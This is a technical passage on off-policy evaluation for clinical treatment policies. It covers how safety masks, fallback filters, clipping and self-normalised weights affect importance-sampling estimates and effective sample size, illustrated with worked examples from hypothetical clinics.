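Kish's formula ignores the returns and assumes that they vary equally whatever the weight. In the clinic's case, it overstates the effective sample size for the ordinary estimator. The clinic needs about 27 logs to match one patient treated under the protocol, so its ten logs are equivalent to about 0.4 of such a patient, not the 3.1 the formula gives. For the self-normalised estimator with many logs, the formula understates the effective sample size, because raised doses always succeed in this example and their rewards do not vary.

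The formula also uses only the logged trajectories, and its result can never be less than 1. It gives the sample of 1,000 an effective size of 3.1, although the second moment of 19,800 implies 0.05. Adding one trajectory with 18 first actions would make the logs represent the evaluation policy better, yet the effective sample size would fall to 1.4 and the mean weight would jump to 1.9. Computing the effective sample size after each decision, from the ratios up to that point, is often more revealing than a single number. By the second moments, the 1,000 logged trajectories are equivalent to 84 after five decisions, seven after ten and less than one after fifteen. An analyst could therefore still say something about the first few months.

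Analysts often apply a cut-off, such as requiring an effective sample size of at least 10% of the logs or capping the share of the total that any one weight can have. These cut-offs are conventions. Chatterjee and Diaconis, for example, introduce their threshold for the largest share with the words "say, 0.01". A percentage of the logs is an especially poor guide because precision depends on the effective number itself. Ten percent of 50 logs is five trajectories, while 1% of a million is 10,000. It makes more sense to calculate the effective sample size from the precision the decision requires. If the clinic's limit is 0.05 falls per patient, with at most one fall each, and it wants a standard error of 0.01 on that figure, it needs an effective sample size of about 475.

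## How a safety constraint changes the importance weights

A safety rule changes only the numerators of the importance ratios and leaves the logs unchanged. How much this harms the estimate depends on how often the behaviour policy took the forbidden actions and how often it took their replacements.

### The mask and the probability it moves

Suppose a clinic has a draft policy $\pi$ and a list of the actions it permits in each state. Let $S(s,a)$ be 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write the action mask as

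$$\pi_e(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,S(s,a)}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,S(s,a').$$

$Z$ is the total probability that the draft policy gives to permitted actions. If the draft raises the dose with probability 0.8, keeps it with probability 0.15 and lowers it with probability 0.05, and a rule forbids raising it, then $Z$ is 0.2. The masked policy keeps the dose with probability 0.75 and lowers it with probability 0.25. In states where the rule permits no action, the formula uses a default policy. A default is also needed where the draft gives every permitted action zero probability, because $Z$ is then zero.

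Renormalising is only one way to enforce a rule. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from *replacement* and *projection*. A replacement filter draws an action from the draft policy and, if the rule forbids it, substitutes either a random permitted action or a fixed fallback action. The resulting policy is

$$\pi_e(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,S(s,a)+\big(1-Z(s)\big)\,\psi(a\mid s),$$

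where $\psi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the substitute is $a$. A projection filter substitutes the permitted action closest to the forbidden one, such as the highest permitted dose.

These methods are equally safe but produce different weights. The mask multiplies the ratio of every permitted action by the same factor, $1/Z$. Replacement with a fixed fallback puts all the removed probability on one action, however rare that action is in the logs. Projection can break the support condition. If a rule caps the dose at 10 mg, every higher dose becomes exactly 10 mg, but a behaviour policy that draws doses from a continuous range has zero probability of choosing exactly 10 mg. In practice, doctors tend to prescribe round doses, so the logs are more likely to contain the capped dose if the cap is a round number.

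In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms. That ranking is based on how well the filtered policies perform when they can be run. Replacement may be the hardest of the three to evaluate from logs alone.

Whichever method the clinic uses, the weights have to come from the policy after filtering. Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added a run-time filter to a learned treatment policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The filter checks each action against four constraints drawn from clinical guidelines before anyone carries it out. On a benchmark derived from intensive-care records, it cut the rate of violations from 22.88% to 0.41% and changed about 21% of the policy's decisions. If those changes were independent, only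 9% of ten-decision trajectories would be unchanged, so an estimate for the unfiltered policy would describe a substantially different treatment from the one patients would receive.

### Trajectories that the mask deletes

In the simplest case, a clinic wants to continue its doctors' current practice without one dangerous action. Suppose the doctors take that action at 10% of visits. Forbidding it divides the probabilities of their other actions by 0.9, so no importance ratio for a single decision exceeds about 1.11, and the two policies look almost identical.

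A single forbidden action gives the whole trajectory a weight of zero. If the behaviour policy has a 10% chance of taking a forbidden action at each decision, only $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, of 50-decision trajectories contain none. Of 10,000 logged trajectories, about 52 have a nonzero weight. Each of these has a weight of $1/0.9^{50}=194$, so the effective sample size is also about 52.

| Share of logged actions that the mask forbids | Largest ratio for one decision | Survivors out of 10,000 after 50 decisions | Weight of each survivor |
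|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 6,050 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 769 | 13 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 52 | 194 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.1 | 70,000 |

Looking at the ratios for single decisions would not reveal this problem, and clipping them would not solve it, because the lost information is in trajectories whose weight is zero. With 100 logged trajectories, there is a 60% chance that all of them have zero weight. The ordinary estimate is then zero, and the self-normalised estimate is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

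Per-decision weighting recovers part of the loss because it still uses the rewards a trajectory earned before its first forbidden action. About 3,490 of the 10,000 trajectories contribute to the estimate of the tenth reward and 720 to that of the twenty-fifth, but still only 52 to that of the last.

The table also shows how an overcautious rule reduces the number of survivors. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a safety check may reject safe actions because it permits only those it can verify. If half of the forbidden 10% were safe, a check that allowed them would leave 769 survivors instead of 52.

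A deterministic policy, which always chooses the same action in a given state, eliminates trajectories in the same way, because a trajectory gets a weight of zero if any of its logged actions differs from the policy's. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, which used the records of 71,863 diabetes patients in Singapore, with about 18 visits each. One of their learned policies agreed with the doctors at 62.5% of visits. If agreement were independent from visit to visit, about one patient in 5,000 would have a record that matched the policy throughout.

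They therefore evaluated a "softened" version of each policy, which keeps the weights above zero by giving every action other than the recommended one a small probability. However, their formula as written also gives forbidden actions some of that probability, so the score reported for a policy that follows the rules is actually for a slightly different policy that occasionally breaks them.

### When the survivors are unrepresentative

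If the forbidden action is equally common in every state, the surviving trajectories are a representative but small sample. But doctors usually take risks for a reason, so the action is more common in some states than in others. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are stable and half unstable, and the doctors take the forbidden action at 5% of visits with stable patients and 40% of visits with unstable ones. After six visits, 73.5% of the stable patients' trajectories survive the mask but only 4.7% of the unstable patients' do, so 94% of the survivors are stable.

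Suppose stable patients would spend five of the six months in the target range under the masked policy and unstable patients two, for a value of 3.5. An analyst who drops every record with a forbidden action and averages the rest will get about 4.8. The importance weights correct this in expectation by giving each remaining record a weight of 1.36 if the patient was stable and 21.4 if unstable, which is possible only if the records show which patients were unstable.

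The correction also works only if the sample includes some unstable survivors. A sample of 100 patients has a 9% chance of including none. When that happens, the self-normalised estimate rises to 5, because it is based entirely on stable patients, and the mean weight falls to about 0.5.

This weakness can mislead a search for a good policy. If a candidate policy assigns unstable patients an action that their doctors rarely chose, those patients' trajectories lose most of their weight and the self-normalised estimate rises, although nobody's treatment has improved. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) calls this effect context avoidance and notes that adding a constant to all rewards cannot remove the incentive under self-normalised weighting, because every policy's estimate shifts by that constant. Restricting the search to logged actions may not prevent context avoidance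 either if the behaviour policy is estimated.

### Displacement onto a rare fallback

Suppose again that the draft policy is the doctors' own practice, that a rule forbids actions with a total logged probability of $q$, and that a filter replaces them all with a single fallback whose logged probability is $f$. The fallback's new probability is $f+q$. The second moment of the ratio for one decision is then

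$$(1-q-f)+\frac{(f+q)^2}{f}=1+q+\frac{q^2}{f}.$$

The last term grows as the fallback becomes rarer. Take three cases that forbid the same actions, with $q=0.1$. The second moment for one decision is 1.11 with renormalising, 1.12 with a fallback that doctors chose half the time, and 2.1 with a fallback that they chose 1% of the time. Over 50 decisions, it is 194 with renormalising, about 290 with the common fallback, and about $10^{16}$ with the rare one.

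Displacement can also do damage when there are no forbidden actions in the logs to delete. At a second clinic, which treats frail patients, the doctors keep the dose at 99% of visits and refer the patient to a specialist at the other 1%. They never raise it. A draft protocol would raise the dose at 30% of visits, and a safety rule replaces every raise with a referral. The evaluation policy therefore keeps the dose with probability 0.7 and refers with probability 0.3, which gives ratios of 0.707 and 30. The second moment for one decision is

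$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.99}+\frac{0.3^2}{0.01}=9.5,$$

and over five decisions it is about 77,000. If the clinic used a mask instead, all the probability would go to keeping the dose. The second moment would be 1.01 per decision and 1.05 over five. Nothing in the safety rule itself decides between these two designs. A referral may well be the better choice for a patient who needed more treatment, but old records can say very little about it.

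Even a filter that seldom intervenes can raise variance dramatically if it selects actions with tiny logged probabilities, a problem described in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019). Nambiar and colleagues' filter enforces four rules of diabetes care. It forbids starting biguanides or SGLT2 inhibitors when kidney function is below a set level, GLP-1 drugs after pancreatitis, and sulphonylureas in patients over 70. When the learned policy's preferred treatment breaks a rule, the filter selects the permitted treatment with the highest predicted value. That treatment may be one that doctors rarely used. The least common of the 13 options accounts for 0.01% of visits, or about 130 of 1.3 million.

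If a filter like this left a policy identical to the doctors' except at 1% of visits, where it switched to an action with a logged probability of 0.01%, the second moment of the importance weight would be 1.98 per visit and about 220,000 over 18 visits. Nambiar and colleagues prove a bound on how much a filter can reduce a policy's value, and the bound shrinks as interventions become rarer. Rare interventions don't guarantee a low variance in the weights, because the variance also depends on which actions the filter switches to.

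### A fallback that the logs do not contain

If the second clinic's doctors had never referred anyone, keeping the dose would have a logged probability of 1 and a ratio of 0.7. The expected weight would be 0.7 for one decision and $0.7^5=0.17$ for five. The other 83% of the protocol's trajectories include at least one referral, so they would be missing from the log.

As with the blood-pressure clinic's drug C, ordinary weighting counts the missing part as a reward of zero. For single decisions, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the resulting bias as

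$$-\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_b(a\mid s)=0}\pi_e(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)\Big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the mean reward of action $a$.

Whether zero is a cautious guess depends on how the outcome is coded. Zero is the worst possible result for a reward between 0 and 1, but the best if the reward is 0 for survival and −1 for death. Sachdeva and colleagues tested this on credit-card data by shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Ordinary weighting then selected much worse policies, although the true ranking of all policies had not changed. In the sepsis part of their study, Nambiar and colleagues code survival as 1 and death as −1, so a missing trajectory would count as an even chance of dying.

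For a safety cost, zero means no harm, so missing support makes a policy look safer than it is. Suppose the limit is 0.05 falls per patient over five visits, and patients at the second clinic have a 2% risk of falling after each visit, whatever the doctor does. The policy's true value is then 0.10 falls per patient, twice the limit. If the logs contain no referrals, the ordinary estimate converges to $0.17\times0.10=0.017$ and the per-decision estimate to 0.039. Both are within the limit, and more data of the same kind will only make the analyst more confident in them.

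The self-normalised estimate converges to 0.10, which is correct only because referral does not affect the risk in this example. It estimates the risk under a policy that never refers anyone, so if patients often fell while waiting to see the specialist, it would miss all those falls.

Analysts sometimes respond to poor overlap by trimming the unsupported cases. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this usually changes the population the estimate describes, which makes trimming unsuitable when those cases are the ones of interest. With a safety filter they often are, because the patients for whom the filter overrides the protocol are the kind the safety rule was written to protect.

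### Fifty equal weights

When a fallback is rare, a small sample may appear more reliable than a large one. Suppose the second clinic has 50 logs of a single decision each. There is a 60% chance that none contains a referral. In that case, every weight is 0.707 and, as in the counterexample by Chatterjee and Diaconis, the effective sample size reaches its maximum, here 50.

The table below shows how the diagnostics change when referrals do appear. It also includes a safety cost, which is 1 for each patient who has to wait for a specialist and 0 for everyone else, so the protocol's true expected cost is 0.30.

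| Referrals among the 50 logs | Chance | Effective sample size | Mean weight | Self-normalised cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 30.6% | 4.5 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 4.8 | 1.88 | 0.64 |

The importance weights have a second moment of 9.5, so the 50 logs carry about as much information as five patients treated under the protocol. The low effective sample sizes are therefore roughly right. The sample with the perfect effective sample size contains no information about 30% of the protocol's decisions, and its estimated cost is zero with an estimated standard error of zero.

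Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace this weakness to the derivation of Kish's formula, which leaves out the estimator's bias. The formula can therefore indicate good performance when the bias is large. It also ignores the outcome, so an effective sample size that is adequate for estimating blood pressure at the second clinic may be useless for estimating a harm that occurs mainly after referrals.

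Switching to another version of the effective sample size does not help. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) lists two common alternatives, one based on the entropy of the weights and the other on the largest weight, and notes that both still depend only on the weights. With 50 equal weights, both also give 50.

Only the mean weight, which *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) also recommends checking, indicates a problem. The mean of 0.71 is alarming because all fifty weights are equal. Its distance from 1 would not normally be alarming in a sample this small, since the true standard error of the mean weight is 0.41. Under the support condition, the expected weight is 1, so weights that never varied would all have to equal 1. Because these all equal 0.707, either the sample is missing some larger weights or the logs lack support.

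An analyst cannot tell from the mean weight whether more data would help. If doctors refer 1% of patients, about 300 logs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one referral, but if they never refer anyone, no number of logs will include one. An analyst who estimates the behaviour policy by counting actions in the 50 logs will put the probability of referral at zero in both cases. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) notes that when the behaviour policy is unknown, the extent of overlap is too, so someone who knows the field has to judge it. For a safety filter, the analyst can list the logged states in which the filter would intervene, count how often doctors took the fallback there, and ask that expert whether doctors ever would.

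### Cautious logs, unsafe logs and limits on expected cost

A constraint can make evaluation easier or harder, depending on whether the people who produced the logs were already careful. This is easier to see with an expected-cost limit than with a mask, because the limit can be tightened gradually.

Suppose raising the dose leads to a fall 10% of the time, keeping it the same never does, and raising it always gives better blood pressure. Without a limit, the best policy raises the dose at every visit. With a limit of 0.05 expected falls per visit, the best policy raises it half the time, and with a limit of 0.02, 20% of the time. A limit of zero has the same effect as a mask that forbids raising the dose. The table gives the second moment of the weight over six independent visits, which is roughly the number of logged trajectories needed to provide as much information as one trajectory from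 the evaluation policy.

| Constraint | How often the policy raises the dose | Cautious logs: doctors raise it 20% of the time | Unsafe logs: doctors raise it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15,625 | 1.9 |
| At most 0.05 falls per visit | 50% | 15 | 459 |
| At most 0.02 falls per visit | 20% | 1 | 72,000 |
| Mask on raising | 0% | 3.8 | 1,000,000 |

When the logs come from cautious doctors, tightening the limit at first brings the policy closer to what the doctors do, and evaluation needs a thousand times fewer records. The gap widens again only when the limit is stricter than the doctors' own practice. When the logs are unsafe, any tightening makes the policy harder to evaluate, so the clinic with the most reason to change its practice has the least useful records for judging the change.

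Research benchmarks often contain unsafe logs. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained policies to imitate all the logged data for a set of simulated robots, which gives an idea of how the logging policies behaved. The imitating policies had a safety cost of 106 on one walking robot and 175 on another, against a limit of 20. A policy that meets the limit on these tasks has to behave very differently from most of the logged behaviour.

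An expected-cost limit also differs from a mask in that it does not rule out every harmful trajectory. A policy that raises the dose half the time can produce any trajectory that the doctors produced, including one with three falls, so none of the weights is zero. An analyst who discards the logged trajectories that exceeded the limit is selecting on the outcome, and the remaining trajectories include those of patients who took a risk and were lucky. In Haroon and Fleming's experiments, policies that imitated only the trajectories within the limit still exceeded it on three of the fifteen tasks. For a simulated swimmer, the average cost was 37 against a limit of 20. Selecting trajectories within the limit therefore does not guarantee that the resulting policy will meet it, and the policy has to be tested separately.

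Recorded medical decisions are more often cautious. The Singapore doctors followed each of the four diabetes rules at between 98.1% and 100% of the visits where it applied. If visits were independent, a mask would leave about 70% of 18-visit trajectories intact at the lowest of these rates. The learned policy trained with a penalty on unfamiliar actions followed the rules at 98.7% to 99.7% of visits without any filter, compared with 88% to 94% for a policy trained without that penalty. Filtering raised the first policy's estimated value only from 3.65 to 3.70. The second policy's estimated value rose from −3.1 to −0.2, but this change is hard to interpret because the standard deviation over three random splits of the data was about 3.

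Some researchers design the constraint to keep the policy close to the logged decisions. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* describes a system for treating low blood pressure in intensive care that gives advice only where doctors appeared to have several reasonable options for similar patients. Its policies had effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts with the same data had reached a few hundred at most. However, such a system can't give advice about patients whom doctors all treat alike, even if that treatment is wrong.

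Limiting the actions allowed at each visit may still not be enough, because a series of familiar actions can lead to an unfamiliar state. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* therefore adds a "guardian" that keeps both states and actions within regions that the clinical data cover. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use the logs and knowledge of which states are unsafe to build a shield that permits only actions the data show to be safe with high probability. Such a shield should tend to exclude actions with few records, which would improve overlap as well as safety.

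Because doctors rarely took the dangerous actions, the logs contain few cases from which to learn how dangerous those actions are. In a simulated problem with 50 states and four actions, Cho and Sun (2024), in *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the largest errors in estimated cost were concentrated on rarely visited combinations of state and action. Such an error matters when the limit is 0.05 falls per visit. If the true risk of a fall after a raised dose were 20% instead of 10%, the policy that raises the dose half the time would cause twice as many falls as the limit allows.

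## Weighting methods that reduce variance, and the bias they add

When importance weights are large, a few trajectories can dominate the estimate. The usual response is to change the weights to reduce this variance, but most changes add bias, typically by pulling the estimate towards zero or towards the behaviour policy's value. Whether the lower variance is worth the bias depends on the number of logged trajectories and, for a safety cost, on the direction of the bias.

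The clinic for frail patients is a convenient test case. Its doctors refer 1% of patients to a specialist and leave the dose unchanged for the rest. Under the protocol, they would refer 30%. With one decision per patient, a referral has a weight of 30 and an unchanged dose a weight of 0.707. The reward is 1 after a referral and 0 otherwise, so the protocol's true value is 0.3. The table gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error), which reflects both bias and variance.

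| Estimator | Expected estimate, 100 logs | Root mean squared error, 100 logs | Root mean squared error, 1,000 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Self-normalised | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Behaviour policy re-estimated from the same logs | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.002 |

The last row looks better than it would in practice, because here the action fully determines the reward.

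### Self-normalised weights

Dividing by the sum of the weights rescales all of them by the same factor. For large $n$, the resulting bias is approximately

$$-\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[w^2(G-V(\pi_e))\big].$$

The estimate is therefore too low when the heavily weighted trajectories have above-average returns. In the example, the formula gives a bias of about −0.06 with 100 logs and −0.006 with 1,000. If the outcome were a harm that occurs mostly after referrals, the same bias would underestimate the harm and make the protocol look safer than it is. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and the random error only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so with enough logs the bias is negligible compared with the random error.

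Self-normalising helps most when returns vary little between trajectories. If every return were the same, the estimate would be exact whatever the weights. The estimate needs its own standard error, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, because it is a ratio of two random quantities. The usual large-sample standard error is the sample standard deviation of $w_i(G_i-\hat V_{\text{WIS}})/\bar w$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $\bar w$ is the mean weight.

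### When per-decision weighting makes things worse

Dropping the ratios of later decisions adds no bias, but correlation between the terms can give the per-decision estimator a higher variance than the ordinary one. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill calculated the exact variances for three problems they built, each with two decisions, deterministic transitions and a behaviour policy that chooses at random. The ordinary estimator had the lower variance in two of them (0.12 against 0.245, and 0.230 against 0.269). In the other, per-decision weighting reduced the variance from 0.542 to 0.453.

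A simpler case shows how this happens. Suppose both policies do the same thing at the first visit, which always brings a reward of 1. At the second visit, the behaviour policy chooses evenly between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward 3, while the evaluation policy takes the unrewarded action 80% of the time. The ordinary estimator multiplies the full return by the full weight, which gives $1\times1.6$ for the unrewarded action and $4\times0.4$ for the other. Both equal 1.6, the true value, so the variance is zero because the fluctuations in the two weighted rewards cancel. The per-decision estimator leaves the first reward unweighted, so the fluctuations no longer cancel and the estimate is either 1 or 2.2.

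Liu, Bacon and Brunskill also prove a sufficient condition for per-decision weighting to be at least as good. The condition is that, for any reward and any decision from that point on, the product of the ratios up to that decision correlates positively with the same product multiplied by the reward. They expect this to hold when the evaluation policy favours highly rewarded trajectories, for example because it is close to optimal. In the two-visit case, the evaluation policy favours the worse action, and the condition fails.

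A safety constraint makes such failures more likely. A constrained policy often gives up reward, and if it is safer than the behaviour policy, its most heavily weighted trajectories tend to be those with the least cost. Per-decision weighting is still a sensible default over long horizons, but for a cost estimate over a few decisions, the standard error is worth calculating with and without it.

### Clipping and shrinkage

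Clipping replaces each weight $w$ by $\min(w,M)$, where $M$ is the cap. The bias for a reward of zero or more is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[\max(w-M,0)\,G\big],$$

the part of the value that the removed weight carried. With a cap of 10, the referral's weight falls from 30 to 10 and the expected estimate from 0.3 to $0.01\times10=0.1$.

With 100 logs, clipping adds a bias of 0.2 but lowers the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.10, so the root mean squared error falls from 0.30 to 0.22. With 1,000 logs, the unclipped estimator's error is down to 0.09, but the clipped estimator's is still 0.20 because more data do not reduce the bias. The two errors are equal at about 200 logs. If the cap stays the same as logs accumulate, clipping will eventually give a larger error than not clipping.

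For trajectories with several decisions, the cap should apply to the product of the ratios. Analysts sometimes cap each ratio separately, but a cap of 10 per decision still allows a weight of 100,000 after five decisions.

*Shrinkage* reduces large weights smoothly. One common formula replaces $w$ with $\lambda w/(w^2+\lambda)$ for a chosen constant $\lambda$. With $\lambda=900$, a weight of 30 becomes 15 and a weight of 0.707 hardly changes. Above $\sqrt\lambda$, the new weight falls as the old one rises, so a weight of 300 becomes about 3. Another version raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots, for example, reduces 30 to 5.5 but also raises 0.707 to 0.84.

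### Why clipping makes a policy look safe

A safety cost $C$ is never negative, and $\min(w,M)$ is never greater than $w$. Hence, for every single trajectory,

$$\min(w,M)\,C\le w\,C .$$

On any set of logs, the clipped cost estimate is therefore never higher than the ordinary one, and its expected value is never higher than the true cost. Lowering the cap can lower the estimate further but never raise it. The first shrinkage formula also keeps the estimate and its expected value within these limits, but taking powers of the weights may not, because it increases weights below 1.

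Suppose the outcome in the example is a cost, such as a long wait for a specialist, and the limit is 0.2. The protocol's true cost is 0.3, so it exceeds the limit. With 1,000 logs, the ordinary estimate falls within the limit by chance about 13% of the time. With weights capped at 10, the estimate falls within the limit more than 99% of the time, and more logs would bring that closer to 100%. An analyst who clips the weights for both reward and cost therefore tends to underestimate the harm as well as the benefit, which can make an unsafe protocol appear safe.

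Recoding the outcome reverses the direction of the error. If the cost $C$ of a trajectory is at most 1, one can estimate the value of $1-C$ with clipped weights and subtract the result from 1. The expected value of this estimate is at least the true cost, even if the logs lack support for some actions. In the example, clipping does not affect the unchanged doses because their weights are below the cap, so the recoded estimate averages exactly 0.3.

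None of this applies if the analyst also self-normalises after clipping, because removing weight from harmless trajectories then shifts the average towards harmful ones. For example, if the cost were 1 for an unchanged dose and 0 for a referral, the true cost would be 0.7, but the clipped, self-normalised estimate would converge to 0.875.

Clipping and self-normalising can also bias diagnostics, such as checks of *covariate balance*, which is whether weighting has made groups comparable on their recorded characteristics. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) reports that when the variance is high, both methods bias this check towards perfect balance. Without them, the ordinary weights varied too much at later time steps to support any conclusion.

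### Switching to a model where the weights are large

Clipping in effect counts the removed weight as an outcome of zero. A model that predicts the outcome from the state and the action may give a better guess. *Switching* uses importance weights where they are small and the model's prediction where they are large. The bias is the model's average error on the switched cases, multiplied by their share of the evaluation policy's decisions. It can be positive or negative, so switching may overestimate or underestimate a cost.

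Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, develop a version for single decisions and deterministic policies. For each patient, they take the logged probability $e$ of the treatment the new policy would choose. If $1/e$ is at most a threshold $\tau$, they use a doubly robust estimate, which adds a weighted correction to a model's prediction. If it is greater, they use the prediction alone. For outcomes between 0 and 1, they bound the mean squared error by

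$$P\big(1/e>\tau\big)^2+\frac2n\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\mathbf 1\{\text{treatments agree},\;1/e\le\tau\}}{e^2}\Big]+\frac2n .$$

The first term covers the bias, assuming the model could be completely wrong on the switched patients, and the second covers the variance. The chosen threshold is the one that minimises the sample version of this bound.

Suppose a protocol refers the 30% of patients who have a certain warning sign, while the doctors refer 1% of patients whether or not they have it. Then $1/e$ is 100 for patients with the sign and about 1 for the others. Keeping all the weights makes the first two terms of the bound about $61/n$, and switching to the model for patients with the sign makes them $0.09+1.4/n$. Switching therefore gives the smaller bound when there are fewer than about 670 logs. But that model must have learned the effects of a referral from the 1% of patients whom the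 doctors referred.

High variance can also lead an analyst to choose the worse of two policies. Liu, Qin and colleagues simulate a choice between a good policy that the logs cover well and a worse one that the logs cover poorly. With a sample of 1,000 people, the worse policy gets the higher unclipped estimate 36.5% of the time, because its estimate varies more and often comes out too high.

### Dropping decisions that hardly matter

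Much of the variance over a long horizon comes from decisions that make little difference to the outcome. In *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, Bossens and Thomas (2022) remove these from the weight by setting the ratio to 1 in a chosen set of states. Write $A$ for the product of the dropped ratios and $B$ for the product of the rest. Since $A$ averages 1,

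$$V(\pi_e)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[ABG]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[BG]+\mathrm{Cov}(A,BG).$$

The estimator averages $BG$, so it leaves out the covariance. Their bound on the variance now grows exponentially with the largest number of visits to the retained states rather than with the whole horizon. At the blood-pressure clinic, the second moment over six visits is nearly 1,200. If the dose mattered at only two of those visits, dropping the other four would reduce it to 10.6.

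Bossens and Thomas find such states in two ways. One estimates the covariance and the variance from the logs for each candidate set and picks a set with a small estimated error. The other fits a model of the environment and drops a state if all its actions have nearly the same predicted future return. In experiments in four domains, the state-based versions had lower variance and better accuracy than the standard estimators they modified. A related method, incremental importance sampling, keeps only the last few ratios before each reward, which assumes that earlier decisions do not affect that reward.

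For a safety cost, the analyst has to repeat the selection with costs in place of rewards, because raising a dose may barely change a patient's readings and still double the risk of a fall. The model-based test is least reliable for actions the doctors rarely took, since a model with few examples of an action may wrongly predict that it makes no difference.

Sometimes the analyst only needs to know whether the new policy is better than the old one. The average of $(w-1)G$ estimates the difference without bias, and logs contribute nothing when both policies give the action the same probability. Suppose the protocol departs from the doctors' practice for 5% of patients, the weights have a second moment of 3.25 among those patients, and half of all patients do well whatever the treatment. With 1,000 logs, the standard error is 0.017 for the protocol's value but 0.0075 for its difference from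 the doctors' value. Subtracting 0.5 from each outcome reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.0053.

Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, applies this idea to live experiments that assign users at random to one of two policies. He weights each outcome by the difference between the two policies' probabilities of taking the action, divided by the action's overall probability in the experiment. If the best constant is subtracted from the outcomes, the variance is never higher than that of the usual comparison of group averages, and it is lower whenever the policies share some actions whose outcomes still vary. The method estimates only the difference between two policies, so it does not help to check whether one policy's own cost stays within a fixed limit.

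### Re-estimating the behaviour policy from the same logs

Replacing the behaviour policy's probabilities with the frequencies in the logs can improve the estimate, even when those probabilities are known. In the earlier example of ten logs from the blood-pressure clinic, the doctors raise the dose with probability 0.2. If a sample contains only one raised dose, the ordinary estimate is 0.51 when it should be 0.9. Using the observed frequency of 0.1 instead gives the raised dose a weight of 8 and the others a weight of 0.22, and the estimate becomes exactly 0.9. It is also exactly 0.9 with two, three or four raised doses. With none, the estimate is 0.1, because reweighting can't supply the outcome of an action that is missing from the logs.

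Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, study sequences of decisions, estimating the behaviour policy from the same logs used for evaluation. Action frequencies in the logs differ slightly from the true policy's probabilities, which they call sampling error, and the weights should correct for the frequencies in the logs. In their experiments, this method often had lower mean squared error than using the true probabilities or estimating them from separate data. Letting the estimated policy depend on earlier states and actions reduced the error further in large samples, even though the true policy depended only on the current state.

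The estimator is biased in small samples. If the family of policies the analyst fits includes the true one, the estimator is consistent and its variance in large samples is no higher than that of the ordinary estimator. The correction covers randomness in the actions but not in the patients' responses. Hanna and colleagues warn that a very flexible model may overfit the logs and raise the variance, and they suggest choosing the model on a separate validation set.

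Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, seems to find the opposite. He tested rules that treat a fixed share of people, chosen by predicted benefit. Ordinary weighting had a relative bias above 10% in 6.3% of test settings when it used the true logging probabilities, and in 37% to 63% when it used estimates. But Li's estimates for each person came from models fitted to other people's data, so they could not correct the sampling error. They were also poor, and the best had a correlation of only 0.30 with the true probabilities. He describes the logging policy as hard to recover and these figures as the hard case. Re-estimation works well when the analyst can count actions in a small number of states, but is much less reliable when the probabilities have to be modelled from dozens of patient characteristics.

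### Weighting by the outcome

Two very different weights can belong to trajectories with the same outcome. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) introduced a method for single decisions that replaces the policy ratio with the ratio of the outcome's probabilities:

$$\frac{p_{\pi_e}(y)}{p_{\pi_b}(y)}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\,w\mid Y=y\,].$$

The new weight is the average of the old weights among logs with outcome $y$. If this weight were known, the estimate would be unbiased and its variance would be no higher than that of the ordinary weighted estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes the method as much more robust than ordinary weighting when there are many possible actions or many patient characteristics.

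It helps more when the outcome depends less on the action. If patients at the second clinic have a 2% risk of falling whether or not the doctor refers them, the ratio is 1 for both outcomes, and the rate of falls in the logs needs no reweighting. With 1,000 logs, the standard error drops from 0.014 to 0.004. If the outcome is 1 only after a referral, the ratio for that outcome is $0.3/0.01=30$, the same as the ratio for the referral itself, and the standard error does not improve. A harm that mainly follows a rare fallback action is close to this second case.

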